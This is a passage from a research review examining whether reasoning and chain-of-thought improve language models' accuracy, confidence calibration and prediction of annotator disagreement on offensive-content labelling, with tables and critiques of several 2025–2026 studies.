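Mistral gained more consistently from reasoning than Qwen and the two proprietary models did. Dong and colleagues attribute this to habits of reasoning that models learn from mathematics. They think Qwen and the proprietary models apply a rigid, proof-like style to questions about human preferences, while Mistral, which is weaker at mathematics, reasons more flexibly. But they compared only four models, two of them anonymous, and Mistral and Qwen differ in much more than mathematical training.

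If they were right, models with more training in formal reasoning should suffer more on subjective tasks. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) provide useful comparisons in *TextReasoningBench*, where they ran models five times on each task, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The table gives macro-F1 without and with the instruction for three tasks. The irony and sarcasm tasks use tweets, and the third task is to identify what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a person or a number.

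| Model | Irony | Sarcasm | Question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.85 → 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.52 | 0.83 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 → 0.66 | 0.32 → 0.53 | 0.82 → 0.76 |

Qwen3, which has a built-in mode for long reasoning, gained more than 0.2 on both irony and sarcasm. Llama 3.1, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, lost 0.08 on irony and 0.10 on sarcasm. These results are the opposite of what the mathematical explanation predicts. Reasoning also lowered all four models' scores on question type, the most objective of the three tasks, so the harm isn't limited to subjective labels.

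Reasoning brought the four models' scores closer together. On irony, they ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 without reasoning and from 0.60 to 0.66 with it. Reasoning helped the models that had scored poorly without it but hurt the one that had scored best. Qwen had a lot of room to improve on sarcasm because only 32% of its direct answers were right, which is worse than a coin flip. Guo and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning typically raised performance by 1% to 3% among five larger models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

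In the financial study, brief reasoning lowered macro-F1 more on sentences with unanimous labels than on the most disputed ones. GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.114 on the unanimous sentences and 0.048 on the most disputed, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.054 and 0.013. This also fits poorly with the mathematical explanation, because if proof-like reasoning clashed with subjective judgement, it should do the most damage where people disagree.

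Reasoning may also make models read too literally. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested this with the words "some" and "or", varying how many tokens each model could use for thinking while keeping its weights fixed. Someone who says "some of the guests were rude" normally implies that not all of them were, although the sentence is literally true even if all of them were. Thinking made reasoning models favour the literal meaning. Whether a remark is offensive often depends on what it implies, so a model that reads this way could miss an insult.

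The experiment didn't use offensive text, so literal reading is only a plausible explanation for the missed insults. The researchers also tried placing a sentence about the speaker's intent at the start of the model's thinking. Doing the same with implicit hate speech would be an easy way to test this explanation.

### Training on explanations

The most favourable results come from systems trained on explanations. The training examples may teach a model how a dataset uses its labels, which would help even if the model then answered without explaining. Writing an explanation before each new label may also help in itself. The cleanest way to separate these effects is to train models on the same posts with and without explanations.

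In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) prepared two small models using HateCOT, a collection of offensive posts with labels, definitions and machine-written explanations. They then trained the models on 16 to 256 posts per label from the target dataset. Next, they had each model write explanations for the correct label and the wrong ones, and trained it to prefer the explanation for the correct label.

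On HateXplain, whose posts people had labelled hateful, offensive or normal, the reported macro-F1 was 0.52 without HateCOT, 0.58 with it and 0.64 after the preference training. The model was prompted to give an explanation before the label in all three cases, so these gains come from the training, not from adding an explanation step.

Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on two of the three tasks when the researchers trained it on all the data without explanations than when they trained it with explanations. The label-only version scored 0.72 on HateXplain, compared with 0.64 for the version trained with explanations, and 0.67 compared with 0.60 on sorting implicit hate into types. The version trained with explanations scored higher on distinguishing implicit hate, explicit hate and harmless posts, at 0.69 compared with 0.62. The HateXplain comparison puts it at a disadvantage because the label-only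 version had about 17 times as much data. On sorting implicit hate, the label-only version scored higher with less than twice as much data.

Swapping explanations between the two models gives better evidence that the explanations themselves matter. The weaker model, a version of T5, reached 0.62 on HateXplain when it learned from its own explanations of 256 posts per label, and 0.66 when Llama wrote the explanations for half of those posts. The number of labelled posts was the same, so better explanations probably made the difference, although the gains on the other two tasks were only 0.01 and 0.02. No Llama model trained on T5's explanations matched the one trained only on its own.

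*ToxiFrench* shows that training on reasoning can lower or raise accuracy, depending on the share of toxic comments in the training data. Qwen3-4B started with an accuracy of 0.772 on a test set of 1,388 French comments, half of them toxic. Training it on comments with reasoning and labels lowered its accuracy to 0.621, because only 4% of the training comments were toxic and the model learned to label most comments harmless. Repeating the toxic comments in the training data raised accuracy to 0.823.

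Accuracy improved further when the researchers put less weight on the reasoning during training. In ordinary training every token counts equally, so a one-word label has little influence beside a long trace. After each pass through the data, the researchers multiplied the label's weight by a factor such as 5 and divided the trace's weight by the same factor. With a factor of 5, a label token counts 625 times as much as a reasoning token after two passes. This raised accuracy to 0.857. Preference training then raised it to 0.865, which amounts to only about 11 more comments labeled correctly.

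The researchers didn't list results for a version of Qwen3-4B trained on the labels alone, so we can't tell how much the reasoning contributed to Qwen3-4B's final score. CamemBERT, a much smaller French classifier that they trained without reasoning, reached 81%.

Training data can also make labels more accurate without any reasoning. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes a set of 274,000 machine-written toxic and harmless statements. Classifiers trained on it improved substantially, particularly at detecting implicit toxicity, which reasoning is supposed to reveal. In another project, explanations written by language models improved the training examples for toxic comments and hateful memes about as much as human-written explanations did. The developers had to design their prompts carefully because the models tended to leave out offensive terms that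 the classifier needed to learn.

### Turning reasoning on and off in moderators

A few recent studies compare moderation by the same model with and without reasoning. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Netflix one, asked DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 to find every violation in 1,400 texts, using 12 categories such as insults, racism and graphic violence. Turning on thinking lowered DeepSeek's macro-F1 from 0.57 to 0.47 and raised its average response time from 9.7 to 70 seconds. GLM also did worse on nearly every measure. When the models had to apply rules that changed with the setting, such as an esports chat or a shopping site, thinking helped only slightly and inconsistently.

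DeepSeek-V3.1 was also one of three models that labelled this benchmark, and people intervened only when all three disagreed. If it produced its labels without thinking, the comparison favours its non-thinking mode. That can't be the whole explanation, since GLM-4.5 also did worse and had no part in the labelling. The size of DeepSeek's drop may be misleading, because macro-F1 gives the 34 examples of drug abuse as much weight as the 575 insults.

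The lack of human labels is a bigger problem in *From Ground Trust to Truth* (Yu, Yun and colleagues, 2025), which covers 9.28 million comments on Korean political news. One carefully designed prompt did about as well as a debate in which copies of a model argued for and against calling a comment offensive. But the researchers scored both methods against a vote among their own automatic systems, so they measured agreement with other models, not accuracy. The prompts and the debate each labelled roughly 80% of comments offensive, compared with about 60% for classifiers trained on older human labels, and nobody knows which rate is closer to what Korean readers would say.

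Reasoning can also improve average accuracy while making a filter less useful. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning raised accuracy in detecting unsafe content but could reduce recall, the share of harmful items a system catches, at thresholds that allow very few false alarms. A platform that needs such a threshold might therefore catch more harmful items with the model that is less accurate overall.

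Newer models gain accuracy from thinking on some quick decisions. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), thinking improved accuracy on image questions for all 13 open models that had a thinking mode, and on video questions for 12 of them. The gains from extra reasoning look smaller for offensiveness, which those questions didn't cover.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) cites results for GPT-5.2 on Reddit comments, half of which broke one of their forum's rules. The model had to name the broken rule or say that there wasn't one. It was right on 54.1% of comments at low reasoning effort and 55.0% at high effort. With about 5,700 comments, that difference could easily be chance. Always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. Adding the best available context raised the high-effort score to 57.7%.

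Moderators' past decisions made a bigger difference to Jev, a model that returns a label without a reasoning trace. Given all of a forum's rules, Jev labeled 48.4% of the same comments correctly. When Mazzoni and Failla also showed it the five most similar comments that moderators had already judged, its score rose to 53.6%, close to GPT-5.2's.

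## Does reasoning make a model's confidence match how often it is right?

Reasoning could make a model's confidence a better guide to which of its labels are likely to be wrong, even if it doesn't make the labels more accurate. A platform could then send only those posts to human moderators. On factual questions, reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than ordinary models. Making one model reason for longer improves calibration less reliably, and it can raise the model's confidence in wrong answers. We can't yet conclude much about offensiveness from either result, because the main study of confidence on offensive posts didn't measure a reasoning model's confidence.

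### Three ways to read confidence

A reasoning trace has different effects on token probabilities, stated percentages and agreement between repeated runs.

Reasoning distorts token probabilities more than other measures of confidence. Once a trace contains "so this tweet is offensive", the probability of the label "offensive" will be close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. This is because the probability now measures how well the label fits the trace rather than how likely the label is to be right.

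In the earlier example, the model read a post as hostile in 70% of its traces and as friendly in the rest. Its average confidence in its chosen label after a trace is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 97%. If the hostile reading is correct, only 70% of the labels are right, so the model is overconfident by 27 percentage points. Running the prompt ten times would reveal most of the uncertainty that the model's stated confidence misses.

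Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches when the correct answer was 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as the trace got closer to stating that answer, and ended higher than when the model answered directly.

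Reasoning usually made the models that Welch and colleagues tested more accurate, but it made their token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The problem was worse in a model trained to reason. Agreement across ten samples remained a reliable guide to which answers were right, and often became a better one. Longer traces went with lower confidence on average, so trace length doesn't explain the worse ranking. The study mainly measured ranking rather than calibration. Some of the uncertainty in its tasks came from the images, so the effect could be a different size for text.

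One workaround is to read the probabilities before the trace ends. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) did this for Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model, stopping the trace 95% of the way through on two of its datasets and asking for the current answer. This avoids the final sentence, but the model may have settled on its answer several paragraphs earlier.

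*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that token probabilities became steadily worse calibrated with each reasoning step. This is weaker support than it sounds, because average confidence hardly changed between steps, so the growing error came from differences in accuracy, not from rising probabilities.

A stated percentage can avoid the problem in principle, because a model can finish a trace with a definite answer and still write "60% confident", but models seldom give a number that low.

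### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

The best evidence in favour of reasoning comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models from the same families. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets asked for facts and four contained exam questions, half of them mathematical. Each model rated its confidence by choosing one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

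The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The table gives the expected calibration error on the two sets of factual questions, first for the ordinary model, then for the reasoning model.

| Models | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| Qwen2.5 → OR1-Preview | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.297 → 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5 → QwQ | 0.129 → 0.063 | 0.297 → 0.226 |
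| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.302 → 0.288 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.207 → 0.063 | 0.403 → 0.226 |

Higher accuracy can't explain all of the improvement in calibration. GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA but still better calibrated. The non-reasoning models were poorly calibrated mostly because they gave high confidence to nearly all their answers. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence bands. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, though it also rarely gave a confidence below 55%.

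I wouldn't put much weight on the Qwen3 row. The results for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical to those for QwQ, to three decimal places, on all 16 measures in the main tables, which looks like a copying error. Otherwise, this row would be the cleanest test, since it compares two modes of one model.

A different experiment provides better evidence. Yoon and colleagues showed three ordinary models a few examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's long traces and prompted them to reason the same way. All three became better calibrated on both sets of factual questions. GLM-4's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. The other two improved less, by 0.02 to 0.05.

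The kind of reasoning seems to matter more than whether a model reasons at all, because the ordinary models in the main comparison also reasoned step by step. To find out what helped, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, then asked the model again for its answer and confidence. Removing the parts where it considered alternatives or backtracked raised the TriviaQA error from 0.042 to 0.161, about as bad as having no trace (0.150). Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 0.109, and removing the passage where the model explicitly assessed its own confidence raised it only to 0.063.

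When traces were cut off at different points, the reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as the trace went on. The ordinary models showed no steady improvement, and on NonambigQA their confidence was most accurate before they had done any reasoning.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage for reasoning models, most clearly on a test called LifeEval. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance.

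Five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six models classed as chat models. The two groups guessed about equally well, with a true chance of being right that averaged 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models. But the reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5%, while the chat models stated 66.5%.

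These groups differ in much more than reasoning. The chat group includes the small Llama 3.1 8B and the older Claude Haiku 3. It also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has an adjustable thinking budget and which other researchers count as a reasoning model. On most tasks, all eleven models were instructed to reason step by step. The most closely matched pair is DeepSeek-R1, with an error of 0.031, and DeepSeek-V3, with 0.124.

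In LifeEval, the right confidence is the share of a population for which something is true, as it would be if a model had to state what share of readers find a post offensive. But a model can work out the answer to a LifeEval question from life tables it may have seen in training, and no such tables exist for how many readers find a tweet offensive.

All the models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. When the guess had to be within one year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. This pattern was much stronger in the chat models.

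Michael and colleagues had also planned to test token probabilities, but they found, as Welch and colleagues did, that a reasoning trace biases these probabilities when it states the answer.

### More reasoning in the same model

The less favourable results mostly come from giving a reasoning model a larger reasoning budget. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of factual and exam questions. The models typically stated more than 85% confidence, even when they were wrong. The paper then tested Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

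In one paper, calibration error fell on average with deeper reasoning, although the paper concludes that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. The error fell by 5.5 percentage points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose by 10.8 points, and it hardly changed on StrategyQA. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose by more.

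The GPQA result shows how both statements can be true. When a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy. If accuracy rose by 10.8 points and the error fell by 5.5 points, average confidence must have risen by about 5 points. So more reasoning raised confidence in both cases, and calibration improved only where accuracy rose more than confidence did.

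Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. On these, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort. Since accuracy on these questions is always zero, the rise means only that the models became more confident in their wrong answers. That is still a problem for anyone who relies on low confidence to find mistakes.

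In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that confidence starts to outrun accuracy once reasoning passes a certain length, because the model keeps building on an early mistake. The idea is plausible, but their data don't support it. They tested reasoning budgets from zero to about 2,048 tokens on 47 trick questions, and only Llama 3.1 8B had results at more than one budget. Its calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015 as the budget grew. They also state that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. Calibration error can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, so the two sets of figures can't both be right for the same answers.

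Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared models that explore alternatives with models that reason briefly, while Mei and colleagues let models that already explore alternatives reason for longer. Both can be right if this kind of reasoning improves calibration at first and then stops helping. Consistent with this, when Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished trace, calibration didn't reliably improve.

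The effect of reasoning also depends on the type of question. More reasoning can correct a mistake in a science problem, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, so on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, confidence can more easily rise without a matching rise in accuracy.

Offensiveness may be more like SimpleQA in this respect. GPT-5.2's accuracy at moderating Reddit comments rose by only 0.9 percentage points between low and high effort. If the model were already overconfident and its confidence rose by 5 points, as the models' confidence apparently did on GPQA, its calibration error would grow by about 4 points. That is an extrapolation from science questions, and confidence may behave differently on questions without a checkable answer.

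What a model reasons about could matter more than how long it reasons. Mei and colleagues gave a finished trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to find flaws, then state its confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose share of answers with confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

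### Experts' confidence in climate statements

All of those questions have right answers. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested models on a task closer to subjective labelling. They used statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. The panel marks many of its statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, depending on the evidence and how far experts agree. The study removed these marks from 300 statements and asked models to supply them.

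Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model without web search, chose the experts' level for 48.7% of statements, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4o and 36.2% for three educated non-experts. A small classifier trained on other statements from the same reports matched the experts more often than any of them, at 53.7%.

The researchers then varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.7% with no thinking to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. With 300 statements, the initial gain is ten more correct answers and could easily be chance. The later fall is 28 fewer correct answers, which is harder to dismiss as chance, although the best and worst of many budgets would differ somewhat even if the budget had no effect.

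Thinking also made Gemini overstate the experts' confidence more. Its average rating was 6% too high with no thinking and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens of thinking. The researchers repeated the test with the International Agency for Research on Cancer's classifications, which grade substances and other exposures by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as Gemini began to think, and its overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

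Lacombe and colleagues describe this as worse calibration, but they didn't measure how confident Gemini was in its own answers. "High confidence" is a label the experts gave to statements, which the model had to predict. A model could be quite unsure whether the experts wrote "medium" or "high", and this test would not show it. The test measured whether the model's labels were too high on average, and a model can avoid that bias while labelling badly. Google's Gemma 2B had almost no bias (0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3) but matched the experts on only 33.9% of statements.

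The result is still useful evidence about bias in subjective labels. Thinking moved Gemini's labels in one direction, much as reasoning led GPT-4.1 to call more financial news positive. Reasoning could likewise lead a moderation model to label more content offensive without changing how certain it is of its labels.

With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the statements come from public reports that give the confidence level right after each one, so the model may have found the answers in its search.

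### Confidence on offensive tweets

The study closest to this question is by Lu and colleagues, who tested twelve models on the MD-Agreement tweets. Besides measuring repeatability and accuracy, as reported earlier, they compared the models' confidence with the five annotators' votes.

Each prompt defined offensive language and told the model to return only "yes" or "no". The researchers ran the model at five temperatures (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and took the share of "yes" answers as its confidence that a tweet was offensive. They calculated the mean squared difference between that share and the share of annotators who called the tweet offensive. This measures distributional alignment, not how well the model's confidence matches how often it agrees with the majority label.

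The table gives this error for four of the models. The last row is a benchmark calculated from the dataset's vote counts. For every tweet, it predicts that 34% of annotators will object, which is the average across the dataset.

| | Unanimous | Four to one | Three to two | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.051 | 0.127 | 0.193 | 0.114 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.066 | 0.154 | 0.202 | 0.131 |
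| Llama 3 70B | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.207 | 0.140 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.188 | 0.243 | 0.231 | 0.216 |
| Always 34% | 0.177 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.109 |

The constant guess beats every model whose confidence Lu and colleagues measured. GPT-4o's confidence still tracked the annotators' votes, with a rank correlation of 0.65, and it was far better than the constant guess on unanimous tweets. It did worse overall because its answers were too extreme when annotators disagreed. On tweets with a three-to-two vote, the correlation was only 0.23.

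The models also tended to label tweets offensive. When three of the five annotators found a tweet harmless, the models agreed with that majority only 46% of the time on average.

Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from the method. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. At a temperature of 1, it answers "yes" in 70% of runs, but lower temperatures exaggerate the more likely answer:

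Chance of "yes" at temperature T = 0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

This gives a 76% chance of "yes" at a temperature of 0.75, 84% at 0.5, 97% at 0.25 and 100% at zero. The average is 85%, so the model looks much more confident than its token probabilities imply. Five runs at a temperature of 1 would have been a fairer test, though the models might still have appeared overconfident.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Eleven of the models answered directly, and the only reasoning model was OpenAI's o1-preview. It matched the majority label on 78.4% of tweets, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o, and did about as well as GPT-4o on tweets whose labels split three to two. But the two models differ in more than reasoning, and o1-preview ran at a temperature of 1 while the others ran at 0 in the accuracy test. Lu and colleagues left o1-preview out of all the confidence results because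 its temperature couldn't be changed. The study therefore shows that models answering directly can be overconfident about contested tweets, but it doesn't test whether a reasoning trace would increase or reduce that overconfidence.

Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the test tweets from 80.1% to as much as 83.9%, but every combination of examples also increased its error on tweets with a three-to-two split, from 0.192 to between 0.198 and 0.211. Qwen2.5-72B, which started out worse, improved on both measures.

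### Training a model to state its confidence

Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not make its stated confidence accurate. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) taught two models the format for stating confidence, then trained them this way on mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error stayed at about 0.21 on new maths problems but rose from 0.419 to 0.609 on GPQA. The 30-billion-parameter model's error rose on both. This suggests that the advantage Yoon and colleagues found comes from how reasoning models explore a question, not simply from rewarding right answers.

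The usual remedy is to add a penalty of (c − z)² for inaccurate confidence, where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. CALIBER applies this idea to two stated confidences. The model gives one before it reasons, which should match how often it solves the problem, and another after it answers, which should match whether that answer is right. If it solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target before reasoning is 0.75 for all eight, and the target after answering is 1 for the six correct answers and 0 for the two wrong ones.

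On maths problems, this gave the smaller model an error of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that asked for confidence only once. Its accuracy was 78.0%, about a point lower than with ordinary training. Finlay and colleagues used the same maths problems to choose which version of each model to report, so the results on other questions are a stricter test. The smaller model's error was 0.093 on GPQA and 0.082 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.127 and 0.121 for the best alternatives. Its error was still 0.296 on SimpleQA, where it got only 5% of answers right.

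The reasoning changed the second confidence slightly. On questions outside mathematics, the second confidence was about 5 points higher than the first when the smaller model's answer was right and 4 points lower when it was wrong.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, find that models almost always give high confidence before this kind of training begins, which makes it hard to train them to give lower figures. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses gave a figure below 50%. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses a model already produces, and the push towards any value is proportional to how often the model gives it. A model that gives "30%" once in a thousand responses will learn very slowly to give it more often.

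Their solution, CalibSFT, is a round of training on examples beforehand. The model attempts each problem 50 times, and the researchers replace its stated confidence with a better one:

Target confidence = 0.5 × (share of attempts that were correct) + 0.5 × (1 if this attempt was correct, 0 if not)

If 40 of the 50 attempts were correct, each correct attempt gets a target confidence of 0.9 and each wrong one gets 0.4. The researchers pick equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model also trains on stating low confidence. They train its reasoning on only the correct attempts, but its stated confidence on all of them.

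Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT lowered calibration error for all five methods tested with Qwen3-8B. With one standard method, the average error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight sets of maths problems and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of other questions. Accuracy rose slightly.

Neither team tried subjective labels, and the choice of target would matter a great deal there. If the majority label counts as correct, the penalty teaches a model to be 100% confident about a three-to-two tweet whenever it can predict the majority. Suppose instead that a randomly chosen annotator decides what is correct each time. If a share p of annotators agree with the model's label, the average penalty is:

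p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when c equals p, so the training would push the model towards 60% confidence when it sides with the majority on a tweet whose annotators split three to two.

Models may be able to learn this kind of doubt without reasoning. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on tweets on which annotators split three to two, and its error on such tweets fell from 0.229 to 0.167, the lowest of any training mix they tried with that model. But its overall accuracy was 74%, compared with 84% when the training also included tweets on which the annotators mostly agreed.

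## Can reasoning models predict how people will disagree?

A model that could predict which posts people will disagree about would help a platform decide which ones need a human moderator. Researchers test this ability by asking a model what share of annotators would call a post hateful, then comparing its answer with the actual votes.

In the most detailed study of this kind, reasoning models usually came closest to the shares of people choosing each label on ordinary items. On items that divided the annotators, ordinary models did better if they wrote out some reasoning first. The second result is the paper's main finding, but it comes mostly from smaller models that imitate DeepSeek-R1. R1 itself did about as well as its ordinary counterpart.

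### Sixty set-ups

In a study published in March 2026, Ni and colleagues compared an ordinary model answering directly, the same model with chain-of-thought prompting, and a reasoning model built from the same base. They tested five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They also varied whether the prompt included five worked examples, and whether the model stated a percentage or gave a label ten times. They ran only 54 of the 60 possible set-ups, because repeatedly sampling the largest models cost too much.

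The largest pair was DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the four smaller reasoning models were distilled from R1.

The test items came from five datasets. One was the Gab Hate Corpus, and three came from GoEmotions, which the researchers turned into separate yes-or-no questions about positive, negative and ambiguous emotions. The fifth was HelpSteer2, in which people chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses. The researchers kept only items with at least four annotators, which left 3,330 Gab posts, about an eighth of that corpus.

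The sample from each dataset consisted of 1,000 items drawn at random and another 200 divisive ones. An item counted as divisive if at least two annotators disagreed with the majority and the minority cast between a third and half of the votes.

Every prompt included annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider where people might disagree and how cultural or social context could affect how they interpret the text. The main results use stated percentages, scored by the absolute difference |p − p̂| between the human and predicted shares.

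### What counts as a win

On the divisive items, the reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts in 18% of 50 comparisons, which covered five model sizes and five datasets, each with and without examples. Among the ordinary models, chain-of-thought prompting beat direct answers in 70% of comparisons.

The 18% win rate counts a reasoning model as winning only if it came closer to the human shares than both versions of the ordinary model, direct answers and chain-of-thought prompting. The paper's results for individual models reproduce the figure only under this strict rule. If all three methods were equally good, each would win about a third of the time. Compared with each version separately, the reasoning models beat direct answers in about half of the 50 comparisons and chain-of-thought prompting in 11.

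Under the same strict rule, the reasoning models won 62% of the comparisons on randomly chosen items. The paper's text says they didn't significantly outperform the ordinary models on these items, although its table marks the 62% as significant.

On divisive items, the full DeepSeek-R1 won five of ten comparisons, while the four distilled models together won four of forty. Over R1's ten comparisons, its average distance from the human shares was 0.227, compared with 0.236 for DeepSeek-V3 answering directly and 0.238 for DeepSeek-V3 with chain-of-thought prompting.

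Ni and colleagues conclude that RLVR-style reasoning harms the prediction of disagreement. Yet R1 is the only one of their reasoning models that learned to reason through RLVR, and it did no worse than V3. Ten comparisons with small gaps can't establish that R1 is better, but they make it hard to attribute the distilled models' losses to RLVR. Something about the distillation could have caused those losses instead.

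Longer reasoning rarely helped. The researchers extended the distilled models' traces once or twice per item, using the same "Wait" method as Yoon and colleagues. Only one of eight tests showed a significant improvement, on randomly chosen items. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models predict the spread of people's answers, also found no benefit from more computation at the time of answering.

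*SimBench* also found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them on divisive ones, so this pattern isn't unique to reasoning models.

### The hate-speech results

The figures for the Gab posts only partly support the headline claim. This table shows the average distance from the human shares, where lower is better.

| Gab posts | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Reasoning model |
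|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no examples | 0.229 | 0.203 | 0.177 |
| Ordinary, five examples | 0.205 | 0.182 | 0.159 |
| Divisive, no examples | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Divisive, five examples | 0.236 | 0.211 | 0.232 |

The reasoning models were clearly the closest on ordinary posts. On divisive posts, they did worse than chain-of-thought prompting but slightly better than direct answers.

The third row may belong to a different dataset. The paper's results for individual models average 0.272, 0.202 and 0.240 for hate speech, and 0.233, 0.207 and 0.222 for the chatbot comparisons, so one of its tables seems to have the two columns swapped. The three methods rank in the same order either way.

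Much of the gain on ordinary posts came from the smallest models. Without examples, the distance at 8 billion parameters fell from 0.290 for the direct answer to 0.194 for the reasoning model. At 32 billion, the figures were 0.158 and 0.148. At 671 billion, V3 with chain-of-thought prompting (0.186) was slightly closer than R1 (0.196). Someone who already has a good model can therefore expect a smaller gain than the averages suggest.

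On divisive posts, the models did worse than a constant guess of 50% would have. The human share on those posts always lies between a third and two thirds, so that guess could never be wrong by more than 0.17, and every average in the bottom half of the table is worse than that. However, the models didn't know that the posts had been chosen for being divisive, and a constant guess of 50% would do badly on posts that nearly everyone finds harmless.

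That is also a weakness of the test, because a model that hedges on everything will score well if the test includes only items that turned out to be divisive. A fairer test is whether a model predicts more disagreement on the posts that people disagreed about more. On ordinary Gab posts without examples, the correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.362 for direct answers, 0.363 with chain-of-thought prompting and 0.374 for the reasoning models. With examples, it was 0.355, 0.380 and 0.416. So the reasoning models were at least as good as the others at predicting which hate-speech posts would be contentious, though none was very good.

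These results do not contradict the finding that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence on factual questions, because predicting how people will vote is a different task from estimating how likely an answer is to be right.

### Asking for a percentage or counting answers

Models predicted disagreement much more accurately when they stated percentages than when their repeated answers were counted. In 120 comparisons, the stated percentage was closer to the human shares 98% of the time on divisive items and 93% of the time on ordinary ones. For example, when Qwen2.5-32B answered directly about whether divisive comments expressed a positive emotion, its stated percentages were off by 0.303 on average, while the shares from counting ten of its answers were off by 0.449.

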